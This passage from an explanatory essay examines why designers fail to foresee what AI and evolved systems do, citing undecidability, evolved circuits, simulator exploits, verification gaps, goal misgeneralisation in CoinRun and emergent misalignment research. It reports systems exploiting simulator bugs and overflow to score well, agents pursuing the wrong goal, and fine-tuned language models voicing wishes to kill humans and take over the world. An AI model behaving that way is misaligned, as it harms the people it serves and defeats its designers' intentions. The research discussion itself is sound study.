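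Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to almost everything we might want to know about what programs do. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's outputs for its various inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can decide any such property. Suppose we want to know whether a boat's control program ever outputs the command to cross the finish line. We can take any program at all and write a controller that first runs it in silence and then outputs the command. The controller outputs the command only if the first program stops, so a procedure that could always answer our question would also solve the halting problem. The same trick works for other properties if we replace the command with a program that has the property in question. (If a program with no output already has the property, we test for its absence instead.)

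These theorems concern procedures that must work for every program, so they do not prevent us from proving that a particular boat finishes. But for any set of true axioms that a computer can list, there is a program that runs for ever although the axioms do not prove that it does. Otherwise, we could settle any halting question by running the program while a computer searched for a proof that it never stops. We can still derive what such a program does at each step, but the axioms do not imply that it will never stop.

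Churchill, Biderman and Herrick show in *Magic* (2019) that the rules of a commercial game can produce the same difficulty. Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering build their own decks from more than 20,000 cards. Churchill and colleagues arrange a two-player game so that neither player has any real choices left, and prove that no general procedure can determine who will win from positions of this kind. They prove this by building a universal Turing machine out of cards. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and a universal one can imitate every other.

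Creature tokens serve as the tape. Each token's colour shows which side of the reading position it is on, its strength shows how far away it is, and its creature type represents one of 18 symbols. The rules force one player, Alice, to cast a spell that kills only the creature at the reading position. The creature's death triggers a card whose wording the players edited earlier in the game. For example, one card creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which means "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left". Other forced spells then move the tape by strengthening the creatures on one side and weakening those on the other.

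If the program stops, a blue creature appears and gives Alice the last colour she needs for a card that wins her the game. If the program never stops, the game is stuck in a loop that neither player can break, which is a draw under the official rules. Predicting whether Alice wins is therefore the halting problem. An earlier version by Churchill needed four players and relied on them to use optional abilities, but the new one uses only compulsory effects. The cards fit into a tournament-legal 60-card deck.

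*Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) claims that another trading card game can act as a general computer. In a 2020 follow-up paper on the older game, *Magic*, players choose numbers that the machine reads as its input. The paper argues that playing well is as hard as deciding which statements of arithmetic are true, which is harder than the halting problem.

Magic: The Gathering is good evidence that ordinary-looking rules can have consequences that no general procedure can settle. But it gives little reason to think the game's designers could not have foreseen a particular combination of cards. Churchill and colleagues had to arrange their position very carefully to build a computer within the game, and most games involve nothing like it.

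The theorems also don't apply when time or memory is limited. If a boat race ends after 100 steps, we can find out whether a controller reaches the finish by running it for 100 steps. A control computer with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so the halting problem is solvable for it in principle. But a finite problem can still be far too large to work through, since even one kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 different states, a number with 2,467 digits.

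### Questions that take too long to answer

If the original boat race were put on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, and the boat could move north, south, east or west at each of its 100 steps, there would be 4^100 possible sequences of moves, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 5 × 10^34 years. That alone doesn't show that nobody could have found the best plan.

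An ordinary computer can find the best sequence of moves in moments by working backwards from the last step. A situation here is the boat's square and the time until the buoy reappears, so there are 900 × 4 = 3,600 of them. With one step left, the computer compares the four possible moves from each situation and records the best result. With two steps left, it adds the points each move earns to the best result already recorded for the situation that move leads to, and records the highest total. It repeats this until it reaches the start. Four moves from each situation at each of 100 steps makes 1.44 million calculations. The method works because two sequences that lead to the same situation at the same step have the same options from then on, so the computer needs to keep only the better one.

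If there are instead 60 buoys, each giving a reward only once, the computer has to track which ones the boat has already collected. There are 2^60 combinations for each square, more than a billion billion. But a large number of situations does not prove that a problem is hard either. If the 60 buoys fill two neighbouring rows of the grid and the boat starts at the end of one row, it can collect them all by sailing along that row and back along the other, with enough time left to reach the finish.

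Computer scientists usually show that a type of problem is hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve another problem they already have good reason to think is hard. Suppose the boat travels through a network of channels with a buoy at every junction that gives points only once, and has just enough steps to visit each junction once. It can collect every point only if some route passes through every junction exactly once. Finding out whether such a route exists is a famous problem, and nobody knows a method that stays fast on every network as the networks grow. Such a method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including those in propositional logic that D'Agostino and Floridi discuss. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

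For some games, including chess generalised to boards of any size, mathematicians have proved that the time needed to work out who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board. But these results describe how the time grows in the worst cases, so they do not show that a particular network of 12 junctions is hard, or that ordinary chess is, since its board has a fixed size.

Hard problems of this kind can look easy once solved. After someone has found a route through all the junctions, anyone can check it quickly, and the designers may look careless for having missed it. The short proof of Erdős's problem 124 is therefore only weak evidence that the problem was easy. Bloom's judgment that the problem was at the level of a maths competition is better evidence, because it concerns how hard the proof was to find.

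However, a problem that is too hard for the designers' computers is also too hard for a boat that carries the same kind of computer. If the boat's planner can find a surprising route, the designers could have run the planner and seen the route first. The difficulty of calculation makes behaviour unforeseeable only when the machine can do more calculation in use than its designers could beforehand, or when it meets more situations than they could try.

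### Behaviour that we can only simulate

Sometimes running a system seems to be the only way to find out what it will do. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a system's behaviour weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and its starting conditions, but only by simulating it.

A standard example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which every square on a grid is either live or dead. At each turn, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. Three live squares in a row alternate between a horizontal and a vertical line. But when people ran the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live squares, they learned that it keeps changing for 1,103 turns before it settles into a stable arrangement.

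It is hard to be sure that no shortcut exists. Someone could simulate the first boat race for all 100 steps and conclude that this was the only way to discover the 80 steps of circling, but solving the inequality 4*n* + 20 ≤ 100 gives the same answer. Some behaviour may therefore be called weakly emergent only because nobody has found the mathematical shortcut yet.

We can prove that no forecasting shortcut works for every program. Suppose a forecasting program could always report by noon what any program would output by midnight. Someone could then write a program that runs the forecast on itself in the morning and outputs something else in the afternoon, making the forecast wrong. This is the halting argument with a time limit, and it supports Wiener's fear that understanding a machine may take as long as the machine's own operation. But it rules out only a forecaster that is fast for every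 program, and designers usually need to forecast just one.

Researchers disagree about what kind of knowledge a simulation gives. Eason, Rosenberger and colleagues (2007), in *What kind of science is simulation?*, quote Robert Axelrod's view that simulation is a third way of doing science, because it starts from explicit assumptions like a deduction but proves no theorems. They also report a suggestion by Joshua Epstein and others that each result is a deduction, although researchers can then reason inductively from many results. This second description fits a designer who tests a boat in a simulator before a race. If the simulator is correct, a run from one starting square shows for certain what the boat will do from there. A hundred successful runs give her good evidence about the other 800 squares, but no proof. Behaviour that occurs from only one of those squares could still surprise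 her, even though a single run from that square would have revealed it.

### Building only what we can prove

Designers might avoid unforeseeable behaviour by building only systems whose behaviour they can prove in advance. No theorem rules this out, because Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs and designers choose which programs to write.

Designers can try to avoid the halting problem by using a programming language in which every loop has a limit fixed before it begins. Every program in such a language stops, but designers may still be unable to tell whether it will ever do something dangerous. Suppose a controller takes a whole number *n* as its input, runs another program for at most *n* steps, and outputs a dangerous command if that program has stopped. Although the controller always stops, deciding whether any input would produce the dangerous command means deciding whether the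 other program ever stops, which is the halting problem again. To avoid it, designers must also limit the number of possible inputs, and checking them all may still take a lot of computation.

Alternatively, designers can use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless. Such a checker can be guaranteed never to approve a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. For example, it could easily enforce a rule that the boat must never enter the same square twice, which would make circling impossible. But the rule would also exclude a boat that has to back out of a dead end. Similarly, D'Agostino and Floridi's simplest logic gives answers quickly because it does not allow suppositions, but for the same reason it misses conclusions that can be reached in ordinary logic.

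Wiener's examples suggest that programmers who insisted on understanding every move in advance would have had to give up the learning programs that could beat them. Noughts and crosses has a complete theory, which gives the best move in every position. In 1960 draughts and chess had no such theory (researchers have since solved draughts by computer), and Wiener thought that war, business and every other form of competition that really interests us lacked one too.

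It often takes less work to prove one important fact about a system than to predict everything it will do. In the boat race, the designers could let an elaborate planner steer for the first 10 steps, then have a simple device take the shortest route to the finish. They could prove that the boat will finish by step 40 without knowing anything about the planner. The boat starts 20 steps from the line and the planner can take it at most 10 steps further away, so the device has at most 30 steps to cover.

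In exchange, they give up whatever the planner might have achieved with more time, and they have no guarantee that it will not ram another boat in the first 10 steps. They also rely on the boat moving exactly one square per step. If there is a current they do not know about, their reasoning is still valid, but the boat may not finish on time.

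## The case that designers lacked facts about the world

A designer can work out every consequence of what she knows and still be surprised, because the AI's behaviour also depends on something she does not know. In the notation above, S and K do not settle whether the behaviour B occurs, and B follows only when we add a further fact W. On this view, the designers' text did not by itself imply the surprising behaviour, and they could not have predicted it by reasoning more about the text.

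Suppose the rules of the boat race specify that the buoy is worth 1 point but not whether it reappears. If it doesn't reappear, a boat can earn at most 11 points, 1 from the buoy and 10 from the finish, and gains nothing by staying near the buoy. If it reappears every 4 steps, the best plan is again to circle for 80 steps and then race to the finish, which earns 30 points. The designers can't tell from the rewards alone which of these races they have set up, so they have to watch the buoy or ask whoever installed it.

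Designers who don't know whether the buoy reappears can still work out that it matters. The boat can wait until step 80 before it has to leave for the finish, so even one reappearance by then would make waiting worthwhile, raising its score from 11 points to 12. A designer who works this out still doesn't know what the boat will do, but she knows to check whether the buoy reappears. Or she can let a boat score from the buoy only once, so that circling earns nothing extra either way.

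W must be a fact the designers could not have deduced from what they already had. Otherwise this explanation would apply to every surprise, including the 80 steps of circling in the original race.

A boat that learns by trial on the real course can act on a fact that its designers never gave it, because it will sooner or later stay near the buoy for a few steps and collect a second point. A planner that works only from the designers' description cannot do this, because it has no more information than they have. In other cases the machine lacks the same facts as its designers, and it fails because they built it on a false assumption, as with the boat in an unknown current.

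### Inner and outer environments

Simon's account of artefacts explains why the reward alone cannot settle whether a system's behaviour was already implied. He describes an artefact as an "interface" between an inner environment (its own material and organisation) and an outer environment (its surroundings). Whether it serves its purpose depends on how well the two fit. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and useless during the Arctic winter, although it is built the same way in all three places.

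Economists can forecast a firm's prices without knowing how it makes decisions, but they still have to know about the sales tax, which is part of the firm's outer environment. In the boat race, the reward supplies the purpose, the planner is the inner environment, and the buoy is part of the outer environment. A good planner fits the boat's course to the conditions on the water, so nobody can predict the course without knowing those conditions.

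Designers can reduce how much they need to know by insulating the artefact from its surroundings. The makers of a ship's chronometer did not have to forecast the waves, because they built a clock that kept time however the ship rolled. The rule that a buoy scores only once protects the boat race in a similar way. But designers must think of a disturbance before they can guard against it.

Sometimes designers learn about a machine's surroundings only by using it. Simon's example is time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, each making different demands on it. Most early designs had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of their performance were badly wrong. Engineers improved them mainly by building them and watching what happened. Simon allows that theory might have made these experiments unnecessary, but he knew of nobody close to the work who could say how.

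### Circuits that used their surroundings

The gates on a digital chip are small groups of transistors that can produce a continuous range of voltages. Designers connect them only in ways that let everyone treat each output as a 0 or a 1, so they can ignore the voltages in between. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, removed this restriction to see what a circuit could do without it.

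Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores a population of designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells in one corner of a rewritable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crossed each cell in a few billionths of a second, roughly a hundred thousand times shorter than the period of the tones. Many people thought the task was impossible.

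The computer loaded every design onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave higher scores to designs with a larger difference between their average output voltages for the two tones. None of the 50 random starting designs could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it with no visible fault.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held the outputs of individual cells at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. He found that 32 cells mattered, and that some of them had no wired path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to any other cell, yet holding it constant badly degraded the circuit's performance. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

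The circuit also depended on laboratory conditions. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C it was exposed to during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a cool evening, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. He worried that the design would fail on another chip of the same type, because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. In the test he reports, he moved the final population to a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score there, another was within 0.1 percent of perfect, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

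A diagram of the cells and wires therefore did not imply that the circuit would work, because that depended on properties of a particular piece of silicon at a particular temperature, which Thompson had not measured. Those properties mattered to anyone who planned to use the circuit somewhere else. But knowing them would not have been enough for him to predict the design. He says that designing such a circuit on paper is impractical because it would mean solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. So the case also supports the view that some consequences are too hard to derive. It was not specification gaming, since Thompson got the tone detector he wanted.

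In one experiment, the result itself came from the circuit's surroundings. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempts to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. In early trials he rewarded only oscillation, which almost never arises by chance among transistors, so he began giving credit for a strong output even if it was just noise.

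Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of measurement to produce a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Other circuits had equally odd dependencies. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because it had been their path to earth. Others worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in one oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent.

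The evolved radio is about as clear a case of a missing fact as any in the history of the subject. The scoring formula contains nothing about radio, and nobody could deduce from it that a computer was transmitting nearby. Layzell had, however, set the formula to ignore frequencies up to 60 Hz, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not count as oscillation. He could have reasoned that any other steady signal in the room would also earn points, since the formula measured the circuit's output regardless of its source. That would have given him a reason to look for radio signals, but he would still have had to look to find out that the computer was transmitting.

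### Faults in simulators

Bird and Layzell argue that nothing like their radio could have evolved in a simulation, because a programmer has to specify in advance every way the surroundings can affect a circuit. Yet simulations have repeatedly surprised the people who wrote them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who used evolutionary algorithms. The accounts were chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they show what can happen but not how often.

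In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and rewarded them for swimming. Some moved through the water at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. His simulator calculated motion by Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant within each short time step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but can build up for fast ones, and the twitching creatures were gaining extra energy from them.

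A simulation of a weight bouncing on a spring can create energy, although a real spring without friction would gain none. Let *x* be the weight's position, *v* its speed, *h* the length of a time step, and *ω* a measure of how fast it bounces. At each step, Euler's method replaces *x* with *x* + *hv*, and *v* with *v* − *hω*²*x*. The energy is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*², and substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + (*hω*)². If *hω* is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 percent in 100 steps. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, the energy grows by 1 percent in every step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps.

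Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them back up. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

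In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a cable attached to two drums. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt's program rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot. The evolved software applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000, and the simulator recorded no force. Feldt first looked for a mistake in his evolutionary algorithm, and suspected the simulated physics only after finding none.

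### Whether a simulator fault is a missing fact

These simulator faults were all in code that somebody had written. That code is part of the specification in the wide sense, which includes the environment, and it implied the twitching swimmers, the vibrating robots and the disastrous brakes. Sims could in principle have derived the extra energy from his own program with algebra like that above. But nothing Layzell wrote implied that a nearby computer would be transmitting. By this standard, the simulator cases belong with the overlooked consequences, and only the physical ones involve missing facts.

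A case is harder to classify when the designers did not write the relevant code themselves. During the development of NERO, a video game released in 2005, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine the developers used. The engine's code implied that robots could climb walls, but the developers did not know about the bug, just as Layzell did not know about the radio signals. For them, the bug was a fact about the world, even though it was in a computer program.

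Designers can also know a fact and leave it out of the specification. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. Everyone involved knew that atoms cannot share a position, but the physicists had failed to notice that their model allowed an arrangement no physicist would consider. When they corrected it, the algorithm found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

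Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They think it is a mistake to dismiss such cases on the ground that the real world has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction. An abstraction leaves out details on the assumption that they don't matter, and the robot's designers had wrongly assumed that the simulator's physics was sound. Designers of a system to manage real traffic might likewise assume that the software routing the vehicles has no security holes. They can make such an assumption without stating it or even thinking of it. As tasks become more complicated, designers can consider fewer of the details, so false assumptions become more likely.

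Thompson's circuit supports this argument because the same thing happened there without a simulator. The abstraction that treats a chip as a set of 0s and 1s implies that a cell whose output goes nowhere cannot affect the circuit's behaviour. Such a cell did affect it, because evolution tested designs on the physical chip, which did not have to match that description.

When an abstraction fails, what the designers should have done depends on where they could have found the fact they missed. Suppose a boat circles because its buoy reappears. If the designers wrote the reappearing buoy into their own rules, they could have worked out the circling from those rules. If the buoy came with a game engine they had bought, they would have had to read the engine's code or run tests. If it is a real buoy in a harbour, which sinks when a boat touches it and then floats back up, they would have had to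 go and watch it. The boat's behaviour and the false assumption are the same in all three cases, but more thought alone would have been enough only in the first. In the others, it might have told the designers what to read or where to look.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge which case we are dealing with. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, and they ask readers to allow for this. Once somebody has explained that large numbers roll over to zero, Feldt's result looks like something he should have calculated. He would have had to suspect that one calculation, among all those in his simulator, before he had any reason to.

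### What a proof leaves out

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested whether designers can rule out surprises by proving that a system will behave as they want. A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers, and it is hard to get right because the computers must stay consistent with one another even when some crash or messages are lost. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had used a computer to check a proof that the code met its specification.

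The researchers read the code, tested it and compared the three systems with one another, and found 16 faults. They spent more than eight months looking for faults in the distributed protocols, the rules the computers follow to stay coordinated, but found none there. Eleven of the faults were in what they call the shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system, the disk and the network. Each of these arose because the shim layer did not behave as the verified code assumed.

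| Where the fault lay | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 |
| Unverified shim layer | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

One of Chapar's faults shows how a system can produce a wrong result even though its proof is sound. Its algorithms depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice. In the researchers' test, one user stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second user read "Request" and stored "Reply". The network then delivered the "NA" update again, and the server changed "Request" back to "NA". A third user could see the reply but not the request that had prompted it, which the proof was supposed to rule out. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds as long as the network has the properties they had stated. They were right about the proof,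 which applies only when its assumptions are true.

Engineers know that some networks duplicate messages, so this fact was not obscure. Verdi's developers made similar mistakes. They assumed that a server would receive a whole request at once, although it can arrive in pieces, and that the computer would finish writing an entry to disk even if it crashed during the write. Like the physicists with their carbon atoms, the developers could have known better, so the study is stronger evidence that developers leave assumptions unchecked than that they had no way to learn the facts.

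The faults outside the shim layer affected the proofs themselves. If the software searching for a proof crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program had passed verification, even one that asserted a falsehood. The researchers also changed seven lines to remove IronFleet's protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed because the specification did not require that protection. IronFleet's developers knew this and did not consider it a fault.

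Proof nevertheless seems to have prevented one kind of mistake, faults in the protocols. In a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol faults, with at least one in each system. They warn against a direct comparison, because those systems are larger and have many more features and far more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods. He wants to know which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources, which the study does not measure. The 12 protocol faults were also a small part of the 555 faults in the sample, most of which were in storage and management tools.

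A checked proof guards mainly against overlooked consequences. It makes it very unlikely that the designers have reasoned wrongly from their premises, but it gives no evidence that the premises are true. It can, however, make the premises easier to find. The faulty parts of the three systems typically came to a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything assumed in the proofs, so testers know where to concentrate.

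For those parts, Fonseca and colleagues built tests that duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt writing to disk and imitate operating system errors. The tests detect 13 of the 16 faults. One of the three they miss is in Verdi, where a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the server trying to bring it up to date. The crash happened because code generated from the verified program ran out of a kind of working memory called the stack. The proof did not deal with memory, so there was no stated assumption about it to test.

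## The case that a training objective does not settle what a system learns

Designers of a trained system write an objective, and a training program then produces the behaviour. The objective scores only what the system does on its training examples, so two systems can earn identical scores in training and behave differently afterwards. When a surprise arises this way, the specification in its narrow sense does not determine the behaviour. Even designers who had worked out every consequence of the objective and knew every relevant fact about the surroundings would not have known what to expect.

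### How training produces a policy

A trained system typically contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns observations into actions. Training begins with weights that are at least partly random. The system acts on an example, the objective scores the result, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that should improve the score. After many repetitions, the designers stop and keep the final weights. These weights define a policy, which the system applies in every situation it meets, including ones the objective never scored.

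Suppose designers train a boat on straight courses, each with a line of buoys marking the shortest route from start to finish. The buoys no longer earn points. Reaching the finish earns 10 points and each step loses the boat a tenth of a point, so a perfect run of 20 steps earns 8. A boat that steers from buoy to buoy earns 8 points, and so does a boat that looks for the finish line and ignores the buoys.

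A boat controlled by only two weights shows why training does not separate these policies. The boat rates each possible move as the first weight times the number of steps the move brings it closer to the next buoy, plus the second weight times the number of steps the move brings it closer to the finish. It then makes the highest-rated move, apart from an occasional random one during training. On a straight course, every move changes both distances by the same amount, so only the sum of the weights affects the route. If the sum is positive, the boat goes straight to the finish. Weights of 2 and −1 therefore get the maximum score, although they would make the boat move away from the finish on a course without buoys.

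The training algorithm adjusts each weight according to the distance it multiplies. Because the two distances always change together, both weights receive the same adjustments, and any difference between them at the start remains at the end. The table shows two boats during training and then on a new course, where the first buoy is to the north and the finish is to the south.

| Starting weights (buoys, finish) | Final weights (buoys, finish) | Points on each training course | On the new course |
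|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.3 | 0.9, 0.7 | 8 | Goes north, after the buoys |
| −0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.9 | 8 | Goes south, to the finish |

The designers wanted a boat that finishes and rewarded it for finishing, but whether training produced one depended on a random difference of 0.2 between two starting weights.

### Turing's ignorant teacher

Near the end of his 1950 article, Turing proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He expects its teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside it, but still able to predict some of what it will do. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thinks learning machines make it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The IBM draughts programs that Wiener described ten years later, which learned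 to beat their programmers, are a good example.

Turing also describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and supposes that there are probably very many solutions. He saw this as a reason to include some randomness in the search. It also means that a satisfied teacher does not know which solution the machine has found.

Turing adds that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. As a rough illustration, a boat that picks one of four directions on each of 900 squares has 4^900, or 2^1800, possible policies. A thousand yes-or-no rewards can form at most 2^1000 different sequences, so at least one sequence must fit 2^800 or more policies. Many of those policies may differ only on squares that nobody cares about, but the rewards do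 not guarantee it. Turing's remedy was to also give the machine orders in a symbolic language.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Designers usually test a trained system on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that systems can do equally well on such a test and still differ in ways that matter. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many systems with equally strong results on the test.

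In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the seed, the number used to start the computer's random number generator. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

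A simpler explanation for the fall in the average is that pixelated pictures are hard and unlike the training data. D'Amour and colleagues base their argument on the spread between copies, because a mismatch between training and use should harm identically trained systems in the same way. This spread varied a good deal. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the copies differed only about twice as much as on the ordinary test.

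They found the same pattern in medical systems. Ten versions of a program that detects eye disease differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their results diverged more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Ten versions of a program that classifies skin conditions seemed to differ in how well they served patients with different skin types. The evidence for the skin program is weaker because only one skin type showed more variation than chance would easily explain, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

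### The coin at the end of the level

Sometimes training produces the same unwanted policy with every random seed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

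Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation", because the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward contained no mistake, since the designers wanted the agent to collect the coin and rewarded it only for doing so.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin 59.13 percent of the time, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that even this small advantage may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding hazards.

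A little variety in training makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go after it. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then find coins in any position.

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents misgeneralised consistently across several seeds. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, yet the agents learned "go right" each time, so something about the network or the algorithm must have favoured it. The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is simpler to represent or gives more frequent feedback. If so, designers could learn from experience which goal agents usually adopt in such cases, even though the objective does not determine it.

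These failures did not surprise the researchers either. They built the levels to produce goal misgeneralisation. They took the ideas for two of their other tests from people who had already predicted a possible failure in each by thinking about what the training data would leave ambiguous.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known recent surprise of this kind comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o then expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

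The training objective rewarded the model for reproducing flawed code. It did not score answers about humans or world domination, so it did not settle what the model would say about them. The flaws in the code did not settle this either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational material.

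Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. The team evidently had not predicted it, but an accidental discovery is weak evidence that nobody could have.

The effect is also less dependable than the most striking answers suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's team chose its eight main questions after seeing interesting results. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to those questions about 20 percent of the time, but only about 6 percent of the time to 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 openly available models, training each with two seeds. For each seed they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Only two models, both with more than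 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger gap was statistically significant.

The length of training mattered too. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models at intervals during about 40 training steps. At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the measured coding skill with one seed and all of it with the other, and neither version was significantly misaligned. By the end, both were. Versions with nearly the same skill at the task therefore behaved very differently elsewhere. (The training objective itself may still have been improving slightly, since it is not the same measure as the skill test.)

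Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Their results give some reason for caution, because adversarial prompts made an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behave much like the fully trained one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common remedies can hide the problem, leaving it to reappear in particular contexts.

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that we can predict where it will appear. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded the internal activity that each of 822 prompts produced in it and measured how far that activity was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73,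 where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Rewriting some of the training data in a different format with the same content, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

These results make the effect less mysterious, but they are not a forecast. The researchers calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and they used the part of each network where it was strongest, which they could identify only after seeing the harmful answers. The distance also depends on the training requests and not on the answers to them, so secure answers to the same requests would give the same distances, even though secure code does not produce the effect. The method therefore helps predict which questions a misaligned model will answer badly, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a new set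 of training data will make a model misaligned.

### The same rewards under a different description

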